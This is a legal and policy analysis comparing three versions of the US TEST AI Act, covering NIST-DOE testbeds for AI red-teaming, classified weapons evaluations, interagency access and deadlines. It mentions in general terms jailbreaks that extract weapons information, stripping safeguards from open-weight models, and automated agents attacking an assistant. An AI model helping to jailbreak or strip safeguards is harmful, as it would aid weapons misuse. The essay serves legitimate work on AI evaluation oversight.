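In computer security, a vulnerability is normally a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. A jailbreak fits this definition because a clever prompt gets a chatbot to explain something it should refuse to explain, such as how to make a nerve agent. But if the developer never added a safeguard and the chatbot answers a plain request, the attacker has not broken anything. The danger comes from the model's capability, and "vulnerability" is not the natural word for it.

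Even then, the reference to weapons would have a purpose. An intruder might steal weapons data from a laboratory's AI system, or manipulate the system into revealing secrets from its training material. Both are data vulnerabilities that could help weapons to spread.

The drafting history also favours the narrow reading. Biden's order directed DOE to build tools for evaluating AI "capabilities to generate outputs" that might represent nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The 2023 text referred to misuse. The 2024 drafters could have used either wording but did not. Lawyers usually treat such a change as deliberate, although it could also reflect a compromise that nobody thought through carefully.

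Other parts of the bill better support a broader reading. The pilot's general purpose is to support the development, red-teaming and blue-teaming of AI systems, and testbeds for vulnerabilities are only one kind it must include. A red team could ask a model about weapons without first deciding whether a correct answer counts as a vulnerability. So the 2024 text probably permits tests of weapons knowledge but does not clearly require them.

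This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. Even if a test of vulnerabilities shows that the safeguards are excellent, testers still need to know what the model can do without them. Biden's order accounted for this by counting a model as a potential security risk even if its maker had added safeguards.

### Does the national security definition leave out a domestic attacker?

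The 2024 text defines national security as "the protection of the United States from foreign aggression" and excludes protection of the general welfare. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover an American using a chatbot to plan a chemical attack on other Americans.

The wording resembles a passage in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cole v. Young* (1956). The government had dismissed a food and drug inspector under a national security law for alleged links to Communists. The Court held that the law covered only activities directly concerned with protecting the country from "internal subversion or foreign aggression", not those that strengthened it only by improving the general welfare. The bill includes foreign aggression and the exclusion for general welfare, but not internal subversion.

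There is no evidence that the drafters took their wording from the case. The same definition appears in the U.S. Senate copy of the substitute that Luján and Thune prepared for the July markup, so it predates the provisions on foreign visitors. The drafters may have wanted to stop "national security" from becoming a reason to test AI for every kind of social harm. That would better explain why the definition excludes general welfare than why it omits domestic threats.

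The gap is smaller in practice than the wording suggests. The 2024 text also covers risks to critical infrastructure, whoever causes them, so it would include an attack on the electricity grid by an American. Testers also examine the system itself, whatever the nationality of a potential attacker. A jailbreak that would help a domestic terrorist make a weapon would usually help a foreign one too, so NIST could study it for that reason.

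The definition could still affect which tests come first. Officials who took "foreign aggression" to mean hostile states might concentrate on expert users and neglect amateurs, who might gain far more from a chatbot's basic advice than a foreign government with its own weapons scientists would. Adding the words "or domestic attack" would make clear that the definition is not limited to hostile states.

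### Dangerous capabilities in the three texts

The 2023 text provides most clearly for testing dangerous capabilities, because it would direct NIST to establish testbeds that examine misuse. Its yearly risk assessments are a little less certain, because they appear in a list of purposes for which the agencies' agreement must secure access to DOE's resources, and no separate sentence orders anyone to carry them out. The classified testbed appears in the same list. NIST and DOE would presumably have treated both as part of their duties, but a later administration that disliked the work would have had some room to avoid it.

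The 2024 text gives officials enough authority to run such tests, especially on systems that agencies use or might use, but reluctant officials could avoid them in several ways. For example, they could meet the requirement to work on vulnerabilities by concentrating on ordinary software flaws.

The word "capability", one of eight properties listed in the 2025 text, is the best opening for tests of dangerous capabilities. A standard for measuring capability could cover how well a model writes summaries or how much it helps a novice with a pathogen. The working group would be the first to choose. It would have at most ten members, including three from Commerce, DOE and NIST. Within a year of its creation, it would have to produce a public strategy identifying the applications or systems to which the standards should first apply. That strategy would probably give the earliest sign of whether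 the pilot would measure dangerous capabilities at all.

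## How the work is divided between NIST and the Department of Energy

Under the 2023 text, NIST would have led the work and coordinated with DOE. Under the 2024 text, the two agencies would have acted jointly at almost every step. The 2025 text would have NIST lead again, with a working group to advise both agencies.

A legal duty to "coordinate" is vague. *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (Kaiser, 2011), a Congressional Research Service study, distinguishes coordination, in which a lead agency directs the others, from collaboration, in which rough equals take part more or less voluntarily. Congress uses the words less carefully. A search done for the study found 21 uses of "interagency collaboration" in federal law, none of them defined.

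None of the texts would set up coordination as Kaiser defines it, because none would let NIST give DOE orders. When NIST leads, its director makes the final decisions about the programme after consulting DOE, but can't decide how DOE's laboratories spend their time.

### Who decides, builds, measures and reports

| | 2023 text | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the final decisions | NIST | NIST and DOE together | NIST, within the working group's strategy |
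| Builds the testbeds | NIST, coordinating with DOE | NIST and DOE together | NIST, collaborating with DOE |
| Chooses the measures of success | Nobody named | NIST and DOE together | The working group |
| Reports to Congress | No report required | NIST and DOE together | NIST |

The 2023 arrangement is the simplest. NIST's director would have set up the testbeds, coordinating with the Secretary of Energy and the head of an existing federal committee on AI. The committee's head would have chosen which other agencies, companies and universities to involve. NIST would have had to hear any DOE objections to a testbed's design but could then have gone ahead anyway. Nobody would have been required to define success for the testbeds or report on whether they achieved it.

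Under the 2024 text, neither agency could have overruled the other. If NIST had wanted a testbed for measuring whether office chatbots leak data, and DOE had wanted one for AI that helps run the electricity grid, they would have had to build both or agree on one. The text includes no way to resolve a deadlock.

The metrics in the U.S. Senate print of the 2024 bill would have measured how well the pilot met the requirements for the agencies' memorandum, including that NIST get the access it needs to DOE. If DOE had provided too little access to its staff or computers, the score should have shown it. However, DOE would have helped choose the metrics and do the scoring.

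Under the 2025 text, the working group would limit NIST's lead. NIST would build the testbeds, but it would have to follow the group's strategy, and the group would choose the metrics for assessing the pilot. The bill doesn't expressly require anyone to apply those metrics, though NIST would presumably use them in its report to Congress. NIST would work "in coordination with" DOE on the pilot and "in collaboration with" DOE on the testbeds. The bill defines neither phrase, and the drafters probably didn't intend a difference in meaning.

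### The memorandum and access to DOE

Every version of the bill would require the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy to sign a memorandum of understanding. Agencies can already do this without a new law. NIST and DOE signed one on AI testing in 2024, and NIST announced another, on using AI for scientific discovery, in August 2026. The Act would make an agreement compulsory and require it to be "sufficient to ensure" access to DOE's resources, personnel and facilities.

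The texts differ on who would get this access and who would decide how much they need:

- The 2023 text would have covered NIST "and other Federal agencies". A health agency could have asked DOE for help with its own AI system. The text names nobody to decide what access is necessary.
- The 2024 text names only NIST, so that health agency would probably have had to go through NIST. It, too, leaves open who decides what is necessary.
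- The 2025 text brings back the other agencies, but they and NIST would get access only "as may be necessary and as determined by the Secretary of Energy".

That last phrase could mean that the Secretary decides how much access is necessary, or that access must be both necessary and approved by the Secretary. DOE decides under either reading, but its discretion has some limit, because a Secretary who refused every request would struggle to show that the memorandum met the "sufficient to ensure" requirement.

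The addition looks deliberate. The drafters seem to have started from the 2023 passage and added the new condition. The U.S. Senate copy of the 2025 text still refers to coordination "required by paragraph (2)", which was the right cross-reference in 2023 but now points to the wrong provision, apparently by mistake. None of the sponsors appears to have explained why the condition was added. A reasonable defence is that DOE has to protect secrets and has many other users for its computers, and that a NIST director is poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot test should take priority over weapons work.

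The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST is an example of what agencies promise each other when no law sets a minimum. The department agreed to make its "best effort within existing processes" when Commerce asked for supercomputer time. Each side pays its own costs and can leave with 30 days' notice, and the document creates no legally binding obligations. Officials signed it in July and August 2024, intending to announce it within 30 days. The public announcement, the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), is dated 30 October, more than two months after the last signature.

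A promise of best effort to provide access would probably not have satisfied the 2023 or 2024 text, because trying to provide access does not ensure it. It might well satisfy the 2025 text, which lets the Secretary of Energy decide what access to give. In this respect, the pending bill would change less than the earlier ones would have.

A legal duty to coordinate doesn't always produce much coordination. In 2005 Congress told DOE to coordinate federal permits for power lines on public land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement that gave the lead to agencies other than DOE.

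### What if DOE says no?

Suppose a federal agency uses an AI assistant, and NIST wants to know whether someone could use it to get help with a nuclear weapon. NIST asks DOE for a month on a supercomputer, so that thousands of AI agents can attack the assistant at once. It also asks for five cleared weapons scientists to write the questions and judge the answers. DOE refuses both requests, saying that the computer is booked for other projects and the scientists are needed to maintain warheads.

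If the Department of Energy refused it computer time, NIST could run a smaller test or, if it had the money, rent machines from a cloud company. Losing the department's scientists would be more serious, because NIST would probably have to drop the nuclear part of the test.

NIST would have had its strongest claim under the 2023 text, which would have required the memorandum to ensure the access needed for several purposes, including work to prevent AI misuse that could spread weapons of mass destruction. NIST could have argued that testing AI for nuclear risks is impossible without nuclear experts. Its claim to the computer would have been weaker because it had alternatives. DOE's best reply would have been that NIST could do the work with fewer scientists, or with the same scientists six months later.

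The 2024 text has a similar access clause, and it would have made DOE jointly responsible for the pilot, so DOE would have damaged its own programme by refusing to lend its scientists. But DOE could also have objected to running the test at all, perhaps by arguing that a model's knowledge of weapons is not a "vulnerability", and NIST could not have overruled it.

Under the 2025 text, DOE would very likely win. NIST could raise the refusal when the two Secretaries reassessed the memorandum, as they would have to every two years. It could also complain to Congress in its report, which would have to identify any resources, funding or personnel that the programme needed, and which DOE would not co-author. That might embarrass DOE, but NIST would write the report only after the first testbed demonstration, too late to save this test.

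No version of the TEST AI Act would let NIST force DOE to cooperate. Federal departments rarely take each other to court, so the NIST director would normally ask the Secretary of Commerce to speak to the Secretary of Energy, and if that failed, the White House would have to settle the dispute. Congress sometimes specifies in advance who will settle disputes between agencies. For example, the U.S. Code has the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, resolve disputes over which agency leads on permits for large infrastructure projects. No version of the TEST AI Act has a similar provision.

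### The classified testbed

The 2023 and 2024 texts provide for a classified testbed "as necessary" but don't specify where it would be or who would run it. DOE would have been the obvious host. Under the 2023 text, NIST, as the lead agency, would have had the better claim to decide whether a classified testbed was necessary. Under the 2024 text, DOE would have shared that decision.

Neither text would have given NIST's staff security clearances, and even officials with clearances have to show that they need secret information for their work before they can see it. The simplest arrangement would have been for DOE's scientists to run the secret part of a test and give NIST only the result. The agencies' 2024 memorandum sets out roughly this arrangement for nuclear threats. DOE leads the evaluations and can share classified outcomes with Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know.

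This is adequate for warning about one dangerous model. It works less well for developing a measurement standard, because NIST could not properly check a method if none of its staff had seen the questions. A classified testbed would therefore need at least a few cleared NIST staff with access to the test.

The 2025 text neither mentions nor prohibits a classified testbed. In their 2024 memorandum, the agencies already allowed for NIST to use DOE's classified cloud systems, subject to the usual security conditions. But if Congress leaves the provision out, NIST's director could no longer tell a reluctant Secretary of Energy that the law expressly provides for classified testing. The working group would be unlikely to make up for the omission, since the Secretary of Commerce would have to publish the group's strategy and many of its members might lack clearances.

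### The AI Testing Working Group

The working group in the 2025 text would have at most ten members. Three would be the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Energy and the director of NIST, or their representatives. They would choose up to seven others from companies and universities. Commerce would hold two of the three government seats because NIST is part of it, although the bill has no voting rules. The bill also sets no balance between companies and universities, so the group could have six company representatives and one professor.

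Agencies whose AI systems NIST might test are not guaranteed a place in the working group, which is a strange omission from a pilot about AI in the federal government. The staff of a benefits office, for example, know which of a chatbot's mistakes would cause someone to lose a payment. Without them, the working group could easily choose measurements that are precise but not very useful.

Read literally, the ban on citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran would exclude an American who also holds Iranian citizenship. It would not exclude a Canadian who works for a Chinese AI company, because it depends on citizenship, not employer. The ban also does not cover the outside experts NIST could hire to help build the testbeds, although other security rules would still apply to them.

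The sponsors' offices describe the group's power slightly differently. Senator Durbin's office wrote in *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025) that the group would "guide" the development of standards. Senator Risch's office wrote in *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025) that it would "develop" them. Durbin's version is closer to the bill. The group would give advice and write the strategy, including a blueprint for the standards, and NIST would then develop the standards on its testbeds. But NIST would have to follow the strategy when building those testbeds, so the group would have more power than an ordinary advisory panel, whose advice an agency can ignore.

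### Are two agencies better than one?

A two-agency design would draw on NIST's long experience writing methods that others adopt voluntarily, as well as the expertise and computers that the sponsors cite. Without NIST, a weapons laboratory might design an excellent test that had no influence on how, for example, a benefits office buys a chatbot.

A second agency can also provide a check on the first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the secret hacking tests under President Trump's June order because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they do not depend on money from AI developers. It accepts that this would take extra time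 and resources but considers those demands manageable.

Most of DOE's national laboratories are also federally funded research centres. NIST could write a test and a DOE laboratory could apply it, or the reverse. Under the 2024 text, however, the two agencies would have built the testbeds, chosen the metrics and judged the results together, which provides much less of a check than giving them separate jobs.

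The objections come mainly from experience with other programmes, as nobody appears to have raised them publicly against the TEST AI Act. One is that two agencies sharing responsibility can blame each other. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a weather satellite programme managed jointly by the Defense Department, NASA and a Commerce agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its costs rose and it was repeatedly delayed. According to Kaiser, one member of the committee overseeing the programme failed to attend its meetings and sometimes contradicted its decisions. The government later broke up the programme, and Defense and NOAA then bought satellites separately.

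The comparison is limited because an AI testbed is much smaller and cheaper than a satellite system, and two agencies are easier to manage than three. But the 2024 text has the same basic weakness, since nobody can settle a disagreement between the partners. The 2025 text deals with this by putting NIST in charge, but it also weakens NIST's claim on DOE's help. A better design might keep NIST as the lead, restore the firmer access clause from 2023, and let a named White House official settle disputes.

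A smaller worry is that the two agencies might build similar testbeds or ask a company for the same model twice. Their work already overlaps somewhat, since both NIST and DOE evaluate models for chemical and biological threats under the 2024 memorandum. A joint programme could reduce duplication by making the agencies plan together, and Kaiser lists less redundancy among the usual reasons for such arrangements. But some repetition is useful in testing. If NIST and a DOE laboratory separately measure how often a chatbot leaks data and get very different results, they learn that the method needs work.

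The objection to having companies on the working group is harder to answer. An AI developer could push for measurements on which its products do well, or argue against measuring a property on which they do badly. The bias needn't be deliberate, since people tend to think that what they are good at is what matters. The earlier texts also provided for companies to take part, but neither gave them a seat on a body whose strategy NIST would have to follow.

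Developers are still worth including because they know how their systems fail, and because companies are unlikely to adopt a standard that engineers consider impractical. Officials would choose the company members, and the public could read and criticise the strategy. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires balanced membership and open meetings when outsiders advise the government, would probably also apply, since the bill does not exempt the group. Even with these safeguards, a developer could still help choose the first systems and properties for NIST to measure. The bill could require members to declare their financial interests and step aside when the group discusses tests of their own products, but the 2025 text does not.

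## Permanent power or temporary pilot: deadlines, money and expiry

NIST could build AI testbeds without any of these bills. Section 22A(g) of the law that governs the institute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, provides that its director "may establish testbeds" to support robust and trustworthy AI. These can examine what might make a system fail or leave it open to attack. The director coordinates with companies and universities, and with other federal agencies "as appropriate", but the section does not single out DOE.

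Congress wrote most of section 22A into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 and added the testbed subsection in August 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117–167*, 2022). The subsection allows the director to build testbeds but does not require it.

| | Current law | 2023 text | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 22A(g) | In force | Rewritten | Repealed | Unchanged |
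| Must NIST build testbeds? | No | Yes | Yes, jointly with DOE | Yes |
| Deadline | None | None | Pilot within one year | Testbeds within two years |
| End date | None | None | Seven years after enactment | None |
| Reports to Congress on testbeds | None | None | Yearly, starting within three years of the pilot's launch | One |
| Money authorized | Through fiscal year 2025 | Nothing new | None | None |

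The 2023 text would have turned the permission into a standing duty by using "shall" in place of "may". Congress does treat the two words differently; in the CHIPS and Science Act, it changed a "may" to a "shall" in another part of NIST's law, on educational outreach. The U.S. Senate copy of the bill gives its purpose as improving "the requirement" for testbeds, although current law contains no such requirement.

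A duty would have helped NIST argue for money and made it harder for a later director to drop the work. But the 2023 text set no deadline or minimum size, so NIST could have taken years or built only a few modest pieces of testing software. Congress would have had to ask to learn what NIST had done.

### What would be left after year seven?

Luján and Thune chose the pilot form themselves, since it already appears in the U.S. Senate copy of the substitute they prepared for the 2024 markup. The version the committee reported, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3162* (2024), would also repeal section 22A(g). The repeal has no delayed date, so NIST would lose the power under that subsection as soon as the bill became law. The pilot would end seven years later, and the bill would not restore the old subsection.

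After year seven, NIST would have less explicit authority to build AI testbeds than it has today. It might not have less authority in practice, because its general powers are very broad. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the institute's purposes. Those purposes include developing methods for testing equipment and systems, such as systems the federal government uses. NIST can also develop test methods for computers, run national user facilities and do similar work that its director considers appropriate.

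Several AI provisions would survive the repeal too. Section 22A would still let NIST support research on measuring AI safety, including how well systems withstand attacks. NIST could also still fund AI research institutes, which the U.S. Code allows to spend that money on testbeds. The CHIPS and Science Act requires NIST to keep supporting AI development, including by expanding its research infrastructure.

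NIST could probably continue the work even if Congress deleted AI testbeds from the law. It tested facial recognition software for many years before section 22A existed, and the bill's heading for the deletion is "Conforming Repeal", a label drafters normally use for removing a provision that a new one has made redundant. A lawyer could still argue that Congress meant NIST to stop building AI testbeds, because it left in place the provisions that expressly mention NIST testbeds for privacy technology, greenhouse gas measurement and advanced communications.

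The repeal would do more damage to NIST's bargaining position. A director defending the testbeds to a sceptical Commerce Secretary would have to combine several general clauses to show legal authority, whereas today one sentence is enough. The memorandum with DOE would expire on the same day as the pilot, so NIST would also lose its guaranteed access to the national laboratories. Nobody appears to have explained publicly why the repeal was necessary. The 2025 text avoids the problem by leaving section 22A(g) unchanged.

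### The 2024 timetable

If the 2024 text had become law on 17 December 2024, the day the committee reported it, and the agencies had used all the time allowed, the pilot would have started in December 2025. NIST and DOE would have had until December 2026 to choose metrics and would have had to give Congress their first evaluation by December 2028. Further evaluations would have followed at least once a year until the pilot ended in December 2031.

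Congress would therefore have had three years after seeing the first results to decide whether to extend the programme. That seems reasonable, although four years is a long time to wait for a first formal finding about AI. The agencies could have published test results sooner, but the bill would not have required them to.

The sunset period would run from enactment, not from the pilot's launch, so any delay in starting would shorten the pilot. If the agencies had missed the first deadline by two years and begun in December 2027, their first evaluation would not have been due until December 2030, a year before the pilot was due to end. Congress avoided this problem in the CHIPS and Science Act, which created a NIST grant programme for cybersecurity education that expires five years after the director awards the first grant.

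An end date usefully makes Congress decide whether a programme deserves to continue, and AI could change so much in seven years that the original testbeds would no longer be worth running. But temporary programmes are harder to staff and budget for. GAO's *Veterans Employment* (2025) examined a five-year pilot that paid for veterans to take technology courses and cost nearly $262 million. The pilot ended in 2024, and Congress then created a successor that runs only until September 2027. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that it could not make a regular budget request for the new programme, because agencies prepare those requests two years ahead and the programme's authority would soon expire. GAO replied that the department could still work out how many staff it needed.

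Seven years is long enough to make staffing less of a problem at the start. It would be a bigger problem towards the end, when skilled testers might leave for permanent jobs just as Congress was reading the evaluations.

### The 2025 timetable

The 2025 text has a chain of deadlines, most of which depend on when the agencies finish the previous step.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after enactment |
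|---|---|---|
| Commerce and DOE sign the memorandum | 180 days from enactment | 180 |
| Commerce sets up the working group | 90 days from signing | 270 |
| The working group finishes its strategy | One year from the group's creation | 635 |
| NIST develops the testbeds | Two years from enactment | 730 |
| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days from completing the first demonstration | 910, if NIST completes it on day 730 |

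If every step took as long as the bill allows, NIST would receive the strategy its testbeds must follow 95 days before the testbed deadline. In that time, it would have to obtain models and computers, arrange access to DOE's facilities and hire any outside experts it needed, though a federal agency can easily spend longer than that on a single contract.

This would get worse if the Secretaries signed the memorandum late, because that would push back the strategy's deadline but not the testbed deadline. If they signed 95 days late, the strategy and the testbeds could both be due on day 730. With any longer delay, NIST might have to either miss the testbed deadline or build the testbeds before it knew what the strategy required.

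All these periods are maximums, and there are good reasons to expect the agencies to finish some steps early. They already have a 2024 memorandum to work from. If they signed a new one in 30 days, set up the working group in another 30 and received the strategy six months later, NIST would have about 16 months left. Its representative on the group could also start preparing while the group was still writing the strategy. A testbed can be mostly software, so NIST might adapt something it already had.

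Still, an earlier federal pilot ran short of time. A 2014 law required a pilot to test ways of reducing paperwork for organisations that receive federal grants and contracts. One part involved a website where construction contractors would file payroll records. The pilot had to collect data over a 12-month reporting cycle and end by May 2017, but officials did not start designing the prototype until late February 2016. GAO calculated that this left "at most a few weeks" to build the real system and still collect a full year of data. In 2019, GAO reported that the pilot had met many, but not all, of its legal requirements.

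The TEST AI Act could correct its timetable by counting the testbed deadline from the strategy's publication, perhaps allowing a year. The current text states no penalty for lateness, so if time ran short, NIST would probably either miss the deadline or build a very simple testbed.

The pilot has no end date. The Secretaries would reassess their memorandum every two years indefinitely, which suggests the drafters expected the work to continue. NIST would avoid the disruption of a sunset, but Congress would have no deadline for deciding whether the pilot had succeeded.

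### Who would pay?

Congress usually funds a programme in two stages. An authorization law creates the programme and often names a sum that Congress may provide for it. An appropriations law, normally passed each year, then supplies the money. None of the three texts authorizes a sum for the testbeds or appropriates any money.

The 2023 text comes closest to authorizing money, because it would have put the new duty inside section 22A, which already authorized $85.18 million for fiscal year 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025. Those sums were for all the AI work under the section, and the authorization ends after fiscal year 2025. The 2024 and 2025 texts would create programmes outside section 22A, so that authorization would not have covered them. NIST has a general authorization through fiscal year 2027. Congress can fund work without a specific authorization, but it also often provides much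 less than it has authorized.

NIST's position fits the loose meaning of "unfunded mandate", a duty without money, though in federal budget law the term refers to costs that Congress imposes on states, local governments or companies. Federal law forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided, so NIST would have to take staff and money from other work, within the limits Congress sets on moving funds, or ask for more.

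Congress sometimes makes a duty depend on funding. The cybersecurity grant programme in the CHIPS and Science Act, for example, is "subject to the availability of appropriations". No version of the TEST AI Act has that phrase, so NIST would have a weaker case for building nothing because it lacked dedicated money, though it could still build something very small.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) did not estimate what the testbeds would cost, but its figures for two House bills from the same year give some idea of the minimum. CBO (2024) expected NIST to need one employee, at a cost of $1 million over five years, to write and update voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI. CBO's *H.R. 9720* (2024) estimated that another set of duties, including work on a process for reporting AI security incidents, would take three employees and $3 million. Both jobs consist largely of meetings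 and writing. A testbed would almost certainly cost more, because it would also need computers, access to models and people to run the tests. NIST's AI testing office has a total budget of only $10 million a year.

The committee approved another bill that summer that would have authorized $5 million for NIST to award in grants to organisations that host meetings on AI standards. The sponsors of the TEST AI Act may have left out a figure because a bill without one attracts fewer objections. But the omission would give NIST and DOE each a reason to hope that the other would pay.

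### What a pilot is supposed to prove

A pilot is a small trial that should help officials decide whether to do something more widely. GAO's *DOD Contracting* (2025) lists five practices for designing one. Officials should set measurable objectives, decide how they will collect and compare data, plan how to evaluate the results, check that the trial could be scaled up, and consult the people it affects.

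The report applied this list to a Defense Department pilot that gave employee-owned companies follow-on contracts without competition. The department had awarded contracts worth over $450 million, one of them to a company that turned out to be ineligible. It wanted to broaden its supplier base but had set no measurable objective. It also had no plan for evaluating whether the pilot worked, and did not know how many companies could benefit if the programme grew.

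Both later versions of the TEST AI Act would use a pilot to assess "feasibility and advisability". A method is feasible if separate laboratories can use it and get similar results, for example when measuring how often a benefits agency's chatbot leaks data. Advisability depends on whether the results led the agency to do something useful, such as fixing or replacing the chatbot, and whether a cheaper method would have worked as well.

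The 2024 metrics, tied to the memorandum's aims, would have dealt mainly with feasibility. The agencies could have scored well on access to DOE and on establishing testbeds without helping anybody. A more useful aim in the memorandum is to improve the reliability and security of the AI systems that federal agencies use. A good metric for that would compare systems before and after testing, and ideally with similar untested systems, but the bill would not have required such comparisons. The agencies could also have waited a year after launch to choose their metrics, and by then it might have been too late to record how the first systems performed before testing.

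The 2025 text handles this part better. The working group would identify metrics in its strategy, before NIST built the testbeds, so NIST would know from the start what to record. But nobody would have a clear duty to use the metrics. GAO found a comparable gap in a Small Business Administration pilot, which had clear objectives and a method for assessing them but no plan to evaluate outcomes.

Neither text addresses how many federal AI systems would need testing if the pilot became permanent. Whether permanence is advisable depends heavily on that number. A method that takes five specialists a full month might suit a few important systems, but it would be impractical for thousands of office chatbots.

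Congress would also learn less from the 2025 pilot than from the 2024 one, because it would get a single report instead of yearly evaluations. According to the U.S. Senate text, that report would review the first demonstration and recommend changes to the pilot. NIST could recommend ending the pilot, but the bill doesn't expressly require a recommendation on whether to continue it.

The report's timing is a bigger problem. It would be due 180 days after NIST completes the first demonstration, but the bill sets a deadline only for developing the testbeds, not for finishing a demonstration on them. If NIST ran out of money or DOE withheld its experts, the demonstration might never finish, in which case the report would never be due and Congress would have to find out on its own that the pilot had failed.

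## What the agencies already do without the Act

NIST and DOE were already working together on AI testing when Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced the 2025 text. His office said the bill would "codify the ongoing collaboration between NIST and DOE to evaluate AI models".

If NIST tests models with DOE because a president has ordered it to, the next president can cancel the order. Codifying the work, or writing it into law, would mean that only Congress could remove the requirement, although reluctant officials might still do the work slowly or badly.

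There is good evidence that the agencies collaborated, though they have published very little of what they found. It is harder to defend the claim that the Act would "codify" this work, because most of it concerned dangerous abilities in the most advanced commercial models, while the 2025 text is about measuring the AI that federal agencies use.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 agreement

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to coordinate with DOE and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available. NIST says that under the order it announced a generative AI challenge and ARIA, a programme for testing how AI systems affect people and society, in spring 2024. That July it released Dioptra, its software for testing attacks on models, and draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models. In its account of this work, NIST does not mention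 a DOE contribution.

The main joint product was the memorandum of understanding that the two agencies signed that summer, which the Department of Energy (DOE) has published. Under the agreement, NIST would negotiate with AI companies for access to models on behalf of both agencies. It would also lead unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. DOE would lead tests for nuclear and radiological threats before and after a model's release. Each agency named a coordinator, and the coordinators expected to meet at least once a year.

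President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation did not cancel the memorandum, which mentions the order as background but rests on the agencies' statutory powers, including section 22A of the NIST Act. The memorandum runs until August 2029 unless either agency withdraws early. Neither appears to have announced a withdrawal or recently confirmed that it still uses the agreement.

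The revocation did remove the order's instruction to provide testing environments. Section 22A(g) still let NIST build testbeds, but didn't require it to. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into CAISI. ETCentric reported that the office's new mandate included developing evaluation methods and conducting evaluations with DOE and several other agencies. So the collaboration remained official policy under the new administration. But a later secretary could withdraw the mandate without Congress, just as Lutnick issued it.

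### Nuclear tests under the October 2024 memorandum

In October 2024 the White House (2024) issued a much more detailed plan, National Security Memorandum 25. The White House put NIST's institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release, and asked it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. DOE would handle nuclear risk, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons work.

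The nuclear plan shows what a classified testbed might involve. The NNSA would need secure facilities and the legal and technical means to move a company's model into them. It would write and update automated sets of questions, and build an interface through which experts could attack the model by hand.

Within 30 days of receiving a frontier model, DOE would complete an initial evaluation of the model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and capabilities. Testers would examine the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out stronger abilities. DOE would share the results with NIST's institute within another 30 days. Each year, DOE would send the President an assessment recommending any corrections.

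The memorandum required DOE to set up a pilot project for classified tests of AI related to chemical and biological weapons. It also required DOE to help write a roadmap with safeguards against misinterpretation, because outsiders may think a government laboratory testing whether AI can design a toxin is trying to obtain the toxin.

The deadlines for all this testing fell after Biden left office, the earliest in February 2025. The memorandum stayed in force because Trump had revoked only the executive order. DOE doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it met the deadlines, or to have published scores from a nuclear evaluation. Withholding some of this information is reasonable because the test questions have to be kept secret.

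Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it and the NNSA had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, and that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well a safeguard sorts conversations, not how much the model knows about weapons, which is what the memorandum asked DOE to find out.

### The TRAINS taskforce

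The broadest joint effort is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST's institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from DOE and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They would work together on new benchmarks, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. One of the ten laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), expected to evaluate models before companies released them. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at the laboratory, said that experts could help determine whether people might use a model for harmful activities (PNNL, 2024).

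TRAINS continued after the change of president. In May 2026, NIST added a note to its announcement saying that the taskforce had continued to expand and included participants from more than ten agencies. That month, several leading American developers agreed to submit models for testing before release, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that TRAINS would evaluate them. The administration did not disclose the terms.

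All this is decent evidence that NIST and DOE's laboratories work together, but it mostly concerns membership and plans. Neither NIST's announcement nor the laboratory's identifies a model that TRAINS has tested or gives a finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the taskforce regularly runs demanding tests or mainly holds meetings.

Scale AI, by contrast, has published results from its work with NIST's testing office. The company developed DualChem, the chemistry exam, under a research partnership that the two began in February 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that Scale could repeat the exercise in any field to give officials "a true governmentwide testing capacity". Scale builds testing systems for government, so it has an interest in that view. Still, DualChem shows that NIST can help produce a serious unclassified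 test without a DOE laboratory as its named partner.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published two months after the bill, partly overlaps with it. The plan recommends that NIST, DOE, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies develop the science of measuring AI models, and that NIST publish guidance to help federal agencies evaluate their own AI systems. Both recommendations are closer to the bill's 2025 text than anything in the TRAINS announcement.

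The plan would have CAISI lead national security evaluations of frontier models, working with agencies that have the relevant expertise. This largely continues the Biden administration's arrangement, with less emphasis on harms such as discrimination.

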